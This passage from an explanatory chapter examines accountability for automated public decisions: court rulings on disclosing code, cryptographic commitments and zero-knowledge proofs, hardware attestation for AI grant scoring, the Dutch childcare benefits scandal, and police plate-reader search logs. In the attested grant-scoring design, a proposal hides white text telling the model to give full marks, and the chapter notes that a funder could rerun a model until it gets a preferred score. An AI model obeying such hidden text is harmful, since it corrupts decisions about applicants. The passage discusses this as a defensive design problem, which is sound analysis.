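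The court ordered the ministry to give Civio the code but did not require it to publish the code, and suggested that conditions such as a duty of confidentiality could limit the risks to the state's copyright. It held that transparency may sometimes require access to code, after the interests in each case are weighed. That is narrower than Civio's (2025) claim that the ruling now applies to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens. An agency whose officials make and explain the decisions could argue that its case is different.

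Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests to test how far the ruling reaches. Its targets include algorithms used in social security and public employment services. Courts elsewhere in Europe do not have to follow the ruling. FSFE notes that a Dutch court case over the code of an app that only streams parliamentary debates ended with the code still secret.

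### When secrecy is justified

People can game a rule when they can easily change what it measures without changing what it is meant to detect. BOSCO's criteria for an electricity discount were already in published regulations, and criteria such as widowhood are hard to game. Some of what a fraud model measures is easier to change. Suppose the invented benefits office's model flags identical earnings in consecutive months. A dishonest claimant who knew this could vary the figures by a few pounds, so the office has a good reason to hide that check. It has little reason to hide that it compares earnings with payroll returns, because a claimant cannot alter what an employer files.

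An agency should therefore justify secrecy for each characteristic rather than for the whole model. The justification weakens with time, since a retired version is of little use to cheats unless its replacement works the same way. The agency can also check some claims at random, which nobody can game even if they know exactly how the model works.

Trade secrets are a larger obstacle in the United States, where agencies buy much of their software. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, cites a study of 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, in which nearly half of the uses involved commercial suppliers. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and covers only records that an agency controls, which often excludes software it licenses. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, people sent NASA dozens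 of requests, but the Act did not cover the records of NASA's main shuttle contractor.

A supplier that has spent years developing a method has a legitimate interest in keeping it from competitors. But that interest is a poor reason to withhold the method from a judge or an auditor who has promised confidentiality. It also doesn't cover the error rates or the agency's own choices, such as the threshold for a flag. It is weakest when the code only translates a statute.

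An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. The Knight Institute essay proposes that agencies weigh a supplier's openness alongside its price and make contracts conditional on sharing data. Houston's school district judged its teachers with a company's secret scores and could not show them the calculations when the teachers sued.

Security is a sound reason to withhold passwords, encryption keys and details of unfixed faults. The agency can usually remove the passwords and keys from the code and fix the faults before publishing the rest. The Tribunal Supremo pointed out that Spain had published the code of its COVID contact-tracing app. It added that outside scrutiny can make software safer, though this works only if someone competent examines the code and the agency acts on what they find. For an old system that nobody maintains, confidential inspection may be better.

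Privacy is rarely a good reason to hide ordinary code, because the program is separate from the data it processes. The court accepted this about BOSCO. Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold trained models, which can retain some of their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got a language model to reproduce passages of its training data, including people's names and telephone numbers. An office that had trained a model on claimants' letters would have good reason not to publish the model.

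### What code leaves out about a trained model

For a statistical score, the code that runs the model may be as short as this:

```
score = weight 1 × characteristic 1 + weight 2 × characteristic 2 + ...
flag the claim if score >= 0.70
```

A reader cannot tell from a model's code whom it flags, because that depends on the weights. If a model has only a dozen weights, publishing them would let claimants work out their own scores. A language model has billions, and nobody can predict its answers by reading them. Outsiders can learn much more from its test results, including error rates for each group, than from its code.

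An outsider also cannot tell whether the code an agency publishes is the code it runs. Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, raised this problem in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that disclosure is often not enough to hold an agency to account and sometimes not necessary. They wanted an agency to show "procedural regularity", meaning that it had fixed its rule before seeing the cases and applied the same rule to everyone. An agency can use cryptography to show this while keeping the rule secret.

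### Sealing a rule in advance

Suppose the invented office offers a one-off hardship payment to people whose monthly income is below a limit. It wants to hide the limit until applications close, so that nobody can adjust their reported income to fall just under it. A real office could seldom justify a secret eligibility rule, because people are entitled to know the law, but a rule with a single number keeps the example short.

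Before applications open, the office sets the limit at £900, picks a long random number, and publishes a fingerprint of the two together, using the same kind of formula that makes a log tamper-evident. Suppose the fingerprint, shortened, is 7b3e. Nobody can work backwards from it to £900, and the random number prevents guessing, as it does in a log. The office cannot later claim that the limit was £850, because it would need a different random number that produced the same fingerprint, and no known method can find one for a full-length fingerprint. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

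A claimant with an income of £870 applies, and the office pays her. When applications close, the office reveals the limit and the random number. She recalculates the fingerprint, gets 7b3e and sees that the office followed its rule. If the office had refused someone with an income of £880, that person could now prove that it had broken the rule.

### Proving the result without opening the envelope

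If the office wants to reuse the limit next year, it may not want to reveal it at all. It can publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The office also publishes a fingerprint of the claimant's income, then proves that the limit behind one fingerprint is higher than the income behind the other.

The office splits each figure into three random parts so that the last three digits of their sum give the figure.

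| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Last three digits of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 412 | 655 | 833 | 900 |
| Income | 290 | 104 | 476 | 870 |
| Limit minus income | 122 | 551 | 357 | 030 |

The office seals each of the three columns of the table, one for each part, in its own commitment. A checker picks two columns at random, the office opens them, and the checker confirms that the subtraction in both is right. The checker learns nothing about the limit, because the unopened part could be any number from 0 to 999. If the office faked the subtraction in one column, the checker has a two-in-three chance of picking that column. The office then splits the figures again and repeats the test. After 13 rounds, an office that cheated every time would have about one chance in 1.6 million of going undetected.

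A complete proof must also show that the columns match the two published fingerprints and that the difference is positive, without revealing that it is 30. These steps use similar disguises but need more rounds. In practice, a formula picks the columns and the office cannot influence the choice, so the office can publish a single proof that anyone can check later. An ordinary computer needs only seconds for a rule this simple. If the office had secretly applied a limit of £850 to this claimant and refused her, it could not have produced a valid proof.

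Kroll and colleagues also applied these tools to the US diversity visa lottery. The State Department had to cancel the 2011 draw because a programming error meant that about 90% of the winners came from the first two days of applications. A department could commit in advance to its program and a secret random number, then combine that number with one drawn in public. Neither staff nor applicants could then rig the draw, and each losing applicant could check that their result was correct.

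The Knight Institute essay objects that this kind of accountability leaves the public out. Developers can satisfy it by showing that they followed their own procedure, while keeping the rule secret and giving nobody else a say in it. This objection is strong for secret eligibility rules, because a claimant refused under a secret limit would know that the office had treated her like everyone else, but not which fact to dispute. The same tools are still useful when the rule is public, because they let an office prove that it ran the code it published.

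### Secret court orders and searches that reveal only matches

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues designed a system for US criminal investigations, where some secrecy is unavoidable. Judges can order technology companies to hand over a person's data and forbid them to tell that person. Many of these orders stay sealed long after the investigation ends, so the public cannot tell how often judges issue them.

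*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018) proposes that the judge post a commitment to each order on a public ledger. The investigators would post commitments to what they requested, and the company to what it handed over. Each would add a zero-knowledge proof that its action was consistent with the others, for example that the company had supplied data only for the accounts named in the order. The public would see that an order existed and that everyone had kept to it, but not whom it concerned.

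The courts would publish totals using secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their figures. Each judge would split their number of orders into random parts, as in the table above, and send each part to a different server. Each server would add up the parts it received, and the sum of the servers' totals would be the national figure. No single server would hold enough information to show how many orders any one judge had issued. In the researchers' tests, the methods were fast enough for the whole federal judiciary. The system would still depend on participants posting their commitments. If a judge left out an order, the company's entry might expose the omission, but an order for which nobody posted anything would leave no trace.

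The same kinds of methods can limit what a search reveals. In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed a string of rural banks. It obtained lists of more than 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near the banks, to find a phone that had been near several of the robberies. In 2014 Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum showed how investigators could learn only the numbers that appeared on every list, and nothing about the other phones.

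Suppose the invented office wants to know which of its claimants are on the tax authority's payroll list. Each side disguises its entries by raising each one to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime. In a toy version, the prime is 23, the office's power is 3, the tax authority's is 7, and one person on both lists has the number 5.

| | After the list's owner disguises it | After the other side disguises it again |
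|---|---|---|
| Entry on the office's list | 5³ leaves 10 | 10⁷ leaves 14 |
| Entry on the tax authority's list | 5⁷ leaves 17 | 17³ leaves 14 |

The two steps give the same result in either order, so the same person always gets the same number, and different people get different ones. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither side can undo the other's disguise. The office learns which of its claimants match, and the tax authority learns only how many names the office submitted.

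HMRC's travel match could have worked this way, with the Home Office listing everyone who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks. The Home Office would not have learned who claimed Child Benefit, but HMRC would still have stopped payments to eligible people, because the method would have accurately matched the same faulty data.

### Hardware that certifies what ran

Proofs take much more computation for language models, because every calculation in the model becomes a step in the proof. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The run itself takes about a second. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the invented office's 5,000 flagged claims would take 1,250 hours, or about a week on eight machines. Proving time has probably fallen since, but it rises with the size of the model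 and the length of the text.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, calls such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights, but gives no figures. The claim seems too strong for an office that needs a few thousand proofs about short letters, but fair for an agency that must score long proposals with a large model.

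Bicakci proposes relying on hardware instead. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot look into. In a process called remote attestation, the processor takes a fingerprint of what the agency loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can check which software ran, without seeing it, by comparing the signed fingerprint with one the agency published earlier.

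In Bicakci's design, a research funder uses a language model to help score grant proposals, and wants to hide the model and the scoring guide so that applicants cannot write for the machine. For each proposal, the system would:

1. take a fingerprint of the file as the applicant submitted it
2. reduce the file to its visible text, and record anything suspicious, such as white lettering that tells the model to give full marks
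3. take a fingerprint of the cleaned text
4. load the approved model, scoring guide and instructions into the sealed area, where the processor certifies them
5. score the proposal, then sign and date a record that links the fingerprints to the output

A panel of people would make the final decision. If an applicant appealed, an independent board could check that the funder had used the approved model and guide, and that nobody had altered the scores afterwards.

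Bicakci presents a design and a security analysis but no prototype or measurements, and says that an agency should measure how much the sealed area slows the model down. The hardware exists, and Microsoft already offers language models that run in such sealed areas. Bicakci also says that a biased model or a bad scoring guide would pass every attestation check. The board would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps the list of approved fingerprints itself.

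The design has other weaknesses. The cleaning happens outside the sealed area, so a board would have to clean the original file again to be sure nothing important had been removed. A language model's output can also vary between runs, so unless a funder had to log every run, it could run a proposal five times, get a valid signature each time, and keep the score it liked.

The argument about gaming also seems weaker than Bicakci suggests. Applicants receive scores and comments, so they can learn what the model rewards. If the funder uses a publicly available model, they can also test their drafts on it. The scoring guide should probably be public in any case, since it determines who gets public money.

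### Valid proofs of wrong decisions

None of the tests in this chapter can show that a rule is fair or lawful. People have to judge that by reading the rule or measuring its results. Robodebt could have passed every test. The department could have committed to its averaging formula in 2015, proved that it applied the same formula to everyone and run it on certified hardware. Each of the more than 400,000 people with an unlawful debt would then have had a valid proof that the department had calculated it correctly.

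Such proofs also cannot show that the inputs are true. If the office used a payroll figure that wrongly included travel expenses, the proof would be valid but the debt would be wrong. The employer could sign the figure, but the signature would only show where the mistake came from.

A proof also covers only decisions made through the system. FBI analysts could use the participants filter without leaving an entry in the log, and an official can stop a payment by telephoning a colleague. The office can prevent some of this by having its payment software reject any change without a proof. Auditors could then compare the number of changed payments with the number of proofs. They would still miss cases that never reach the payment software, such as when staff persuade someone not to apply.

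The invented office could publish the code for its benefit rules, because nobody gains unfairly from knowing them. For its fraud model, it could publish the main characteristics, the error rates and, before using each new version, a commitment to that version. Auditors would get the model itself in confidence. If a claimant later alleged that the office had changed the model to target her neighbourhood, opening the commitment would show which version the office had promised to use, but somebody would need the power to make the office open it.

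## Giving oversight bodies the power to act

A court could order the office to open that commitment, but only if the claimant sued. An ombudsman could usually demand to see it but could not make the office act on what it showed. Logs and audits do little for claimants unless someone who reads them can also force a change. The table compares the main bodies that could fill this role, whose powers vary by country.

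| Body | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power to stop a system | Power to compensate or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | High | What the parties disclose or the judge orders | Law, with outside experts on software | Yes, once somebody sues | Can often award damages |
| Data protection authorities | High | Can demand documents and inspect systems | Data protection, some software | Can ban a use of personal data | Can fine, if national law lets them fine public bodies |
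| National auditors | High | Wide access to records and staff | Spending and management | No | No |
| Ombudsmen | High | Files and staff | How agencies treat people | No | Can only recommend compensation |
| Internal inspectors | Low, since the agency or its ministry employs them | The closest | Know the system well | Only if managers agree | Can refer staff for discipline |
| Legislatures | Depends on the governing majority | Can demand papers, though ministers may withhold them | Few technical staff | Yes, by changing the law or the budget | Can fund compensation and remove ministers |

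Suppose an audit of the invented benefits office finds that the model flags blameless people three times as often in group B as in group A. The internal inspector may know first, but works for the managers who chose the model. The national auditor can publish the finding, perhaps a year later. The data protection authority can stop the office from using the data but cannot repay anyone. A court could order repayment, but few people in group B will know that a model flagged them, so few will sue. Claimants therefore depend on these bodies acting on each other's findings. In the Netherlands, that took most of a decade.

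### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Under a 2005 law, the tax authority paid it in advance, based on the parents' own estimate, and checked later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and keep proof. If the authority revised an allowance, the parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery".

The Dutch parliament later asked the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, what had gone wrong. According to the Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), the authority applied this clause by reclaiming the whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share, even when they had acted in good faith. Some had to repay about €30,000 a year for several years. In 2009 the government's own lawyer had advised the authority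 to lower the allowance in such cases and assess each family individually, but the authority chose the stricter reading.

For example, suppose the state pays 90% of a family's €10,000 childcare bill, or €9,000, and the family can prove it paid only €500 of its €1,000 share. Its proven costs are €9,500, so it would be entitled to 90% of that, €8,550, and would have to repay €450. Under the authority's "all or nothing" approach, it would have to repay the full €9,000.

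In 2013 it emerged that a gang had recruited people abroad to register in the Netherlands, claim housing and healthcare subsidies, and go home. Politicians demanded a crackdown on all benefit fraud. The tax authority set up an anti-fraud team, which assumed that 80% of the parents it investigated were dishonest. In one investigation it stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, but found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. In 94% of these cases the label was unjustified, because staff had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents what it was.

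### What the model did, and what it did not do

An IT system introduced in 2011 used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for officials to examine. The model learned from correct and incorrect past applications, and citizenship was one of its many indicators. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using citizenship this way was discriminatory. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018.

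The model did harm by sending more foreign families for checks, but it did not set the size of the debts. Even if the model had been perfectly fair, the family in the example would still have owed €9,000 once an official looked at its receipts. A proportionate rule would have reduced that debt to €450, although the biased model would still have sent more foreign families for checks. The anti-fraud team also worked from colleagues' tips, so some families would have lost their allowance without any model. Removing citizenship from the software would have ended one serious wrong but left most of the debt in place.

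### How the overseers failed

Some parents won in the lower courts. The tax authority appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing approach from 2012 until October 2019. The Council also advises on draft laws, and its advisers had warned against passing this one without a hardship clause. The authority seems to have left its general instructions out of the files it gave the courts, so judges may not have known that they were reviewing a policy applied to thousands of families. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the authority could reclaim part of an allowance and had to weigh the consequences for the family. The wording of the law had not changed, so it had never required the harsh reading.

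The national ombudsman reported on 232 of the families in August 2017 and recommended compensation. The government did not offer compensation and left parents to apply for it. That year Sandra Palmen, the tax authority's chief legal adviser, wrote a memo setting out serious problems with the system. Officials should have filed the memo but did not, and they omitted it from a briefing for the responsible minister in 2019. In October 2020 parliament received a version without the most important passages, and it received the full text that December.

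Parliament had known about the high repayments since September 2014, but only a few members pursued the issue. People who spoke to the Venice Commission blamed coalition politics, in which members of governing parties face strong pressure not to criticise ministers. The government also withheld papers, saying they contained officials' personal opinions.

Journalists, the parents' lawyers and those few members eventually forced the matter into the open. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government.

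A Council of Europe press release, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), said the mechanisms of the rule of law did "eventually" work. Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) called the opinion evasive. The press release is accurate, but the delay caused much of the harm. If the court had read the law in 2012 as it did in 2019, families would have been spared seven years of these debts.

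### Compensation and reform

Parliament added a broader hardship clause in 2020. The government promised to publish the papers behind its decisions and to stop treating officials' opinions as secret, and ministries began setting up inspectorates to pick up warnings from staff. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021) and the tax authority €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people (*Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Fines on a ministry mostly move public money from one account to another. The first fine was also small, equal to the basic €30,000 compensation for about 92 parents.

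Compensation is still under way. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling claims for additional damages completes about 300 a month, but needs to complete 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, as the government intends. At the current rate, more than 5,000 claims would miss that deadline. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the minister responsible.

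The scheme has also compensated parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), citing the newspaper *NRC*, reports that the finance ministry wrongly paid at least 20,000 such parents €30,000 or more each, a total of at least €600 million that it will not reclaim. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this as well, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

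Other claims remain open. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that families whose children were taken into care are angry that the government, despite a promise, is not reassessing all their files for now. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one affected mother because the state had reclaimed large sums for eight years without properly considering the children's interests. The court called the case exceptional and has yet to set the damages, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

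### Software that Parliament never sees

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that British government software escapes scrutiny at every stage. When an agency designs or buys a system, outsiders often cannot find out who made it. Of the 55 systems on the Public Law Project's register, at least 29 had undisclosed or unknown developers. One immigration tool selects cases using nationality, age and a third protected characteristic, which the government blacked out in the documents it released.

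Ministers do not have to submit software to Parliament before launching it, as they would a new law. Select committees can examine it afterwards but have little power to stop it. A court may accept the government's account without looking at the data or code. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think judges did this in several pandemic cases, and they call the result "ignorance about harm", because nobody outside government knows enough to ask whether a system is lawful.

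They propose compulsory impact assessments before an agency builds or buys a system. They also propose making algorithmic audits part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to give judges the relevant facts. The Dutch case supports the second proposal, since fuller files might have shown judges the scale of the policy much earlier. The case gives less reason for confidence in Parliament, because Dutch legislators debated the 2005 law, heard the warning about hardship and passed it with only a narrow exception.

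Parliamentary approval could even weaken the courts. British judges may not question proceedings in Parliament, so a minister might argue that a system Parliament had examined was beyond challenge. It would be better for Parliament to vote on what a system may decide and which errors are tolerable, and to leave courts free to examine how it runs. The Court of Appeal did this in 2020, when it examined the evidence on a Welsh police force's face recognition and found its use unlawful.

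### Removing the overseer

An overseer with access and expertise is still weak if the government can remove its members. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews Section 702 surveillance, needs three of its five members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican and no quorum. In 2023 those three had formed the majority that recommended requiring court approval before the FBI could read the results of searches for information about Americans. Two of them sued. A federal judge ruled their removal unlawful in May 2025, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold.

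The Board kept working. Its staff published their Section 702 report in April 2026, with one member named on the cover page. They could do so because a full Board had approved the project in December 2024, a month before the removals, and had adopted a policy in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. The Board also gave Congress a classified version of the report.

The report's favourable findings have some value. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be making improper searches on the old scale. But when Congress considered renewing the law in 2026, it had only the staff's analysis, whereas the 2023 report had given it a majority view and dissents to weigh against each other.

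Legislators can make an overseer harder to disable by limiting the grounds for dismissal, keeping members in office until their successors arrive, and dividing the power to appoint them. The Dutch ombudsman has this kind of protection because the lower house of parliament appoints the ombudsman for six years. That independence did not help the 232 families, because the government was free to ignore the ombudsman's recommendation. A law could require an agency to accept an ombudsman's finding within, say, three months or defend its refusal in court.

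### Enforcing the EU AI Act against public bodies

Each EU country must name authorities to enforce the AI Act. The data protection authority generally does this for systems used in policing, migration and the courts, and a market surveillance authority chosen by the country does it for benefits systems. The authority can demand documents, obtain source code if other checks are not enough, and order an agency to correct a system or stop using it.

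Under the EU's AI Act, a company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 of the Act lets each country decide whether, and how far, to fine its own public bodies. The same breach could therefore cost a benefits agency millions in one country and nothing in another. The GDPR gives countries a similar choice. The Netherlands fines ministries, while Germany generally exempts public authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €750,000 for most breaches of the AI Act.

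The power to stop a system matters more to claimants than the fine. But the authority will have nothing to enforce against benefits agencies until the agencies' duties for high-risk systems start.

### Contracts and whistleblowers

An oversight body may not have the legal power to inspect a supplier's computers. The Knight Institute essay describes American police forces refusing to release audits and test results because of nondisclosure agreements with the companies that sold them software. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2017 but would not tell its members which systems the city was using.

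An agency's contract with an AI supplier should let the agency, its auditors and the courts see logs and test results and run their own tests. It should require the supplier to announce changes to the model and help with appeals, and it should void any secrecy clause that would block an overseer. Legislators can set some of these terms by law for every contract. In 2019, Idaho barred makers of software that assesses defendants before trial from claiming trade secret protection to withhold evidence in criminal cases.

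Cheap contracts need the same terms. In March 2020 England's health service gave the software company Palantir a £1 contract to help build a COVID data store, using a fast procedure for minor purchases that required no public tender. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite an account that the contract became public only after privacy campaigners asked questions. The extension cost £23.5 million, and by then changing supplier would have been harder.

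Staff often see a fault before auditors do. A 2019 EU directive protects employees and contractors who report breaches of EU law. It bans retaliation, requires the employer to prove that a dismissal had another cause, and lets people go straight to an outside authority. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Palmen's warning mainly concerned Dutch benefits law, which the directive alone would not cover, so countries also need rules that protect people who report breaches of national law.

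Job protection would not have got the memo read, however, because officials kept the legal warning from the people who could have acted on it, as happened in Robodebt. When an agency's lawyers warn in writing that a system may be unlawful, the agency could be required to send the warning to the national auditor in confidence, with a reply due within a month.

### The cost of more oversight

Officials object that more oversight slows services and deters lawful action. The FBI's "audit fatigue" may be an example. In 2005 the Dutch Council for the Judiciary raised a similar objection to hardship clauses, which it thought would lead to frequent appeals. The Venice Commission accepts that a general clause can lead to frequent appeals and leave policy to judges, but thinks the answer is a narrower clause that is still effective.

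The objection applies most to adding another approval to every routine decision. If a second official spent 10 minutes approving each of the invented office's 100,000 payments, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours and delay money that most claimants are owed. The objection applies less to a power to halt a system after an audit finds a serious fault, because an overseer would seldom use it. An order to halt a system should stop new suspensions and debt collection but let payments continue, and it should lapse after a few weeks unless a court extends it. If the overseer was wrong, the office would have collected some debts late.

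## Applying these safeguards to surveillance run by AI

A benefits office can collect a debt later if an overseer wrongly halts collection, but a police force that has to stop a search may miss an attack. Governments often cite that risk when they ask for more secrecy and lighter oversight. People debating surveillance therefore tend to treat privacy and security as a trade-off. In a 2018 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that automation could make the trade-off less severe.

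Garfinkel gives the example of a bag that may contain a bomb. An officer who opens the bag to check also sees everything else in it. With a sniffer dog, the officer learns little except whether there is a bomb, and the owner can see the dog and hear whether it barks. Software could screen data in the same way, so that a person looks only at what it flags. Garfinkel also argued that people can read source code but not an officer's mind, that software can keep reliable logs, that one program is easier to audit than many analysts, and that its accuracy is easier to measure.

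### Scanning a million faces

Garfinkel acknowledged that a sniffer dog fully protects privacy only if it never barks at the wrong bag. Suppose police use software to scan a million faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| No alert | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
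| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the alerts are right, because only one passer-by in 10,000 is wanted. In the invented benefits office, one claimant in 50 was overpaid, so 20% of the model's flags were right even though its false-alarm rate was 40 times as high. For half of the surveillance alerts to be right, their false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

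The software still does not flag 99.9% of people, and someone it flags is about 800 times as likely to be wanted as a random passer-by. That justifies a second look at the picture, but not an arrest. Officers would need about 18 hours to check every alert for one minute each. If they kept every correct alert and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, police would stop 190 people, 100 of them by mistake.

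The mistakes may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.3% for a fifth of the passers-by and 0.05% for everyone else. The average is still 0.1%, but that fifth accounts for 600 of the 1,000 false alarms. A commuter who resembles someone on the list may set off a false alarm every morning.

Garfinkel's point about measurement holds up fairly well. Police can put volunteers on the watchlist, have them walk past the camera and count how many it recognises. They could not test an officer's memory for faces on nearly the same scale. But police cannot predict from a supplier's accuracy figure alone how many alerts will be correct on a particular street, because that also depends on how many wanted people walk down it.

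A camera network can also start looking for protesters as soon as somebody loads a different list, whereas a dog trained to find explosives can't be switched to that task overnight.

### What licence-plate logs revealed

American police forces have used a system with some of the features Garfinkel wanted. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies roadside cameras that photograph every passing car and record its plate and colour, along with the time and place. Officers can search records from their own cameras and those of thousands of other agencies. The software prompts them for a reason and logs it.

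The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving "protest" as the only reason. Police in Tempe, Arizona, seem to have looked for any red vehicle on the road around the time of one demonstration. A few of the searches were to protect protesters, for example from drivers who had threatened them. Techdirt, a technology news site, reports that more than 80 agencies used stereotyping terms for Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

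Other searches were for trivial matters. Between January 2025 and March 2026, school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches to check whether families lived in the district, which was over half of all their searches in that period. EFF also found 26 agencies that had run searches because of noise complaints.

Garfinkel hoped that automation would end abuses such as "LoveInt", intelligence analysts' slang for looking up a partner or an ex. But *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents of plate-reader misuse, including romantic stalking. The cameras collected the data automatically, but a person still chose whom to search for.

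Outsiders could find these patterns because one company's software had logged searches in the same way for thousands of agencies, which supports Garfinkel's argument. However, the log was only as informative as the reasons officers typed, and about 20% of those were as vague as "investigation" or "suspect".

Searches of police license plate cameras have been hard to audit. California bars its police from sharing license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The Ark, a local newspaper, examined searches of the cameras in Tiburon, a small town near San Francisco, from July to December 2025. It found 16,029 potentially illegal searches by 41 agencies, with two sheriff's offices accounting for 96% of the total. The police department's own audit had named only 23 agencies, and the keywords it used would have found only about 500 of the searches.

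The word "potentially" is needed because The Ark counted searches whose stated reason mentioned a federal agency or a task force with federal members. Tiburon's police chief replied that such a mention does not prove that anyone shared data illegally. But the department would have to investigate to find out, and its policy is to check "at least five" outside searches a month, out of more than 200,000. Five random checks a month for six months would have about a two-in-three chance of missing every search The Ark identified. A random sample of 300 would have a 98% chance of including at least one.

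Flock has since changed the log. Officers now choose a type of crime from a menu, and the software rejects some reasons, including terms related to immigration. The menu may make vague entries more precise, but a dishonest officer can pick an acceptable reason and run the same search. A better check is to compare the reason with other records. One Tiburon sergeant ran 12 searches at about 3 a.m. for a stolen vehicle, though The Ark found no vehicle reported stolen there in the previous ten months. San Jose has proposed requiring a case number for every search, which would make this comparison routine.

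Flock, which lets agencies see logs of searches by outsiders, also removed the officers' names and the license plates they searched from those logs. It cited officer safety and the integrity of investigations. Critics say this breaks a state law that requires agencies to keep a record of both. A single program is easier to audit than many analysts only as long as the company that runs it keeps recording what auditors need.

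Publishing a full log would expose the movements and plates of people who had done nothing wrong. Van Pelt, in *Who Watches the Watchers?*, defends publishing unredacted logs and credits them with exposing a Milwaukee officer whom prosecutors charged with misuse. A compromise would replace each plate with a code that stays the same from search to search. Anyone could then see if an officer had looked up the same car 40 times, and an independent auditor with the full log could find out whose car it was.

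### Secret models in court

Reading the software is a weaker check than Garfinkel suggested. He granted that AI is often a black box, though less of one than a human brain. Clarke (2022), in *Responsible application of artificial intelligence to surveillance*, argues that a neural network has no reasoning behind its inference to disclose, so the most anyone can tell a suspect is that the data and the current weights produced the result. Testing partly makes up for this, because an auditor can run the same model on thousands of files that differ in one detail, which nobody can do with a detective. But the auditor needs access, and two court rulings in 2020 were based partly on a lack of access.

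SyRI combined Dutch government records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, using a risk model that the government kept secret. In 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). According to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the main reasons were that SyRI was too opaque, collected too much data and had vague purposes. The court could not be sure what kind of software it was. A University of Antwerp summary identifies "transparency in the interest of verifiability" as the key to the ruling. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology to fight fraud, but required enough information for someone to check the technology. The government did not appeal.

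In *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of live face recognition, which Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, had encountered while shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. The court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The supplier had refused to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges understood the refusal but held that neither it nor having an officer check each alert released the force from its duty to check the software for bias.

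The court also held that scanning Bridges had been proportionate, because the effect on him was slight. The ruling therefore left police free to use face recognition under clearer rules, and they then used it much more. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

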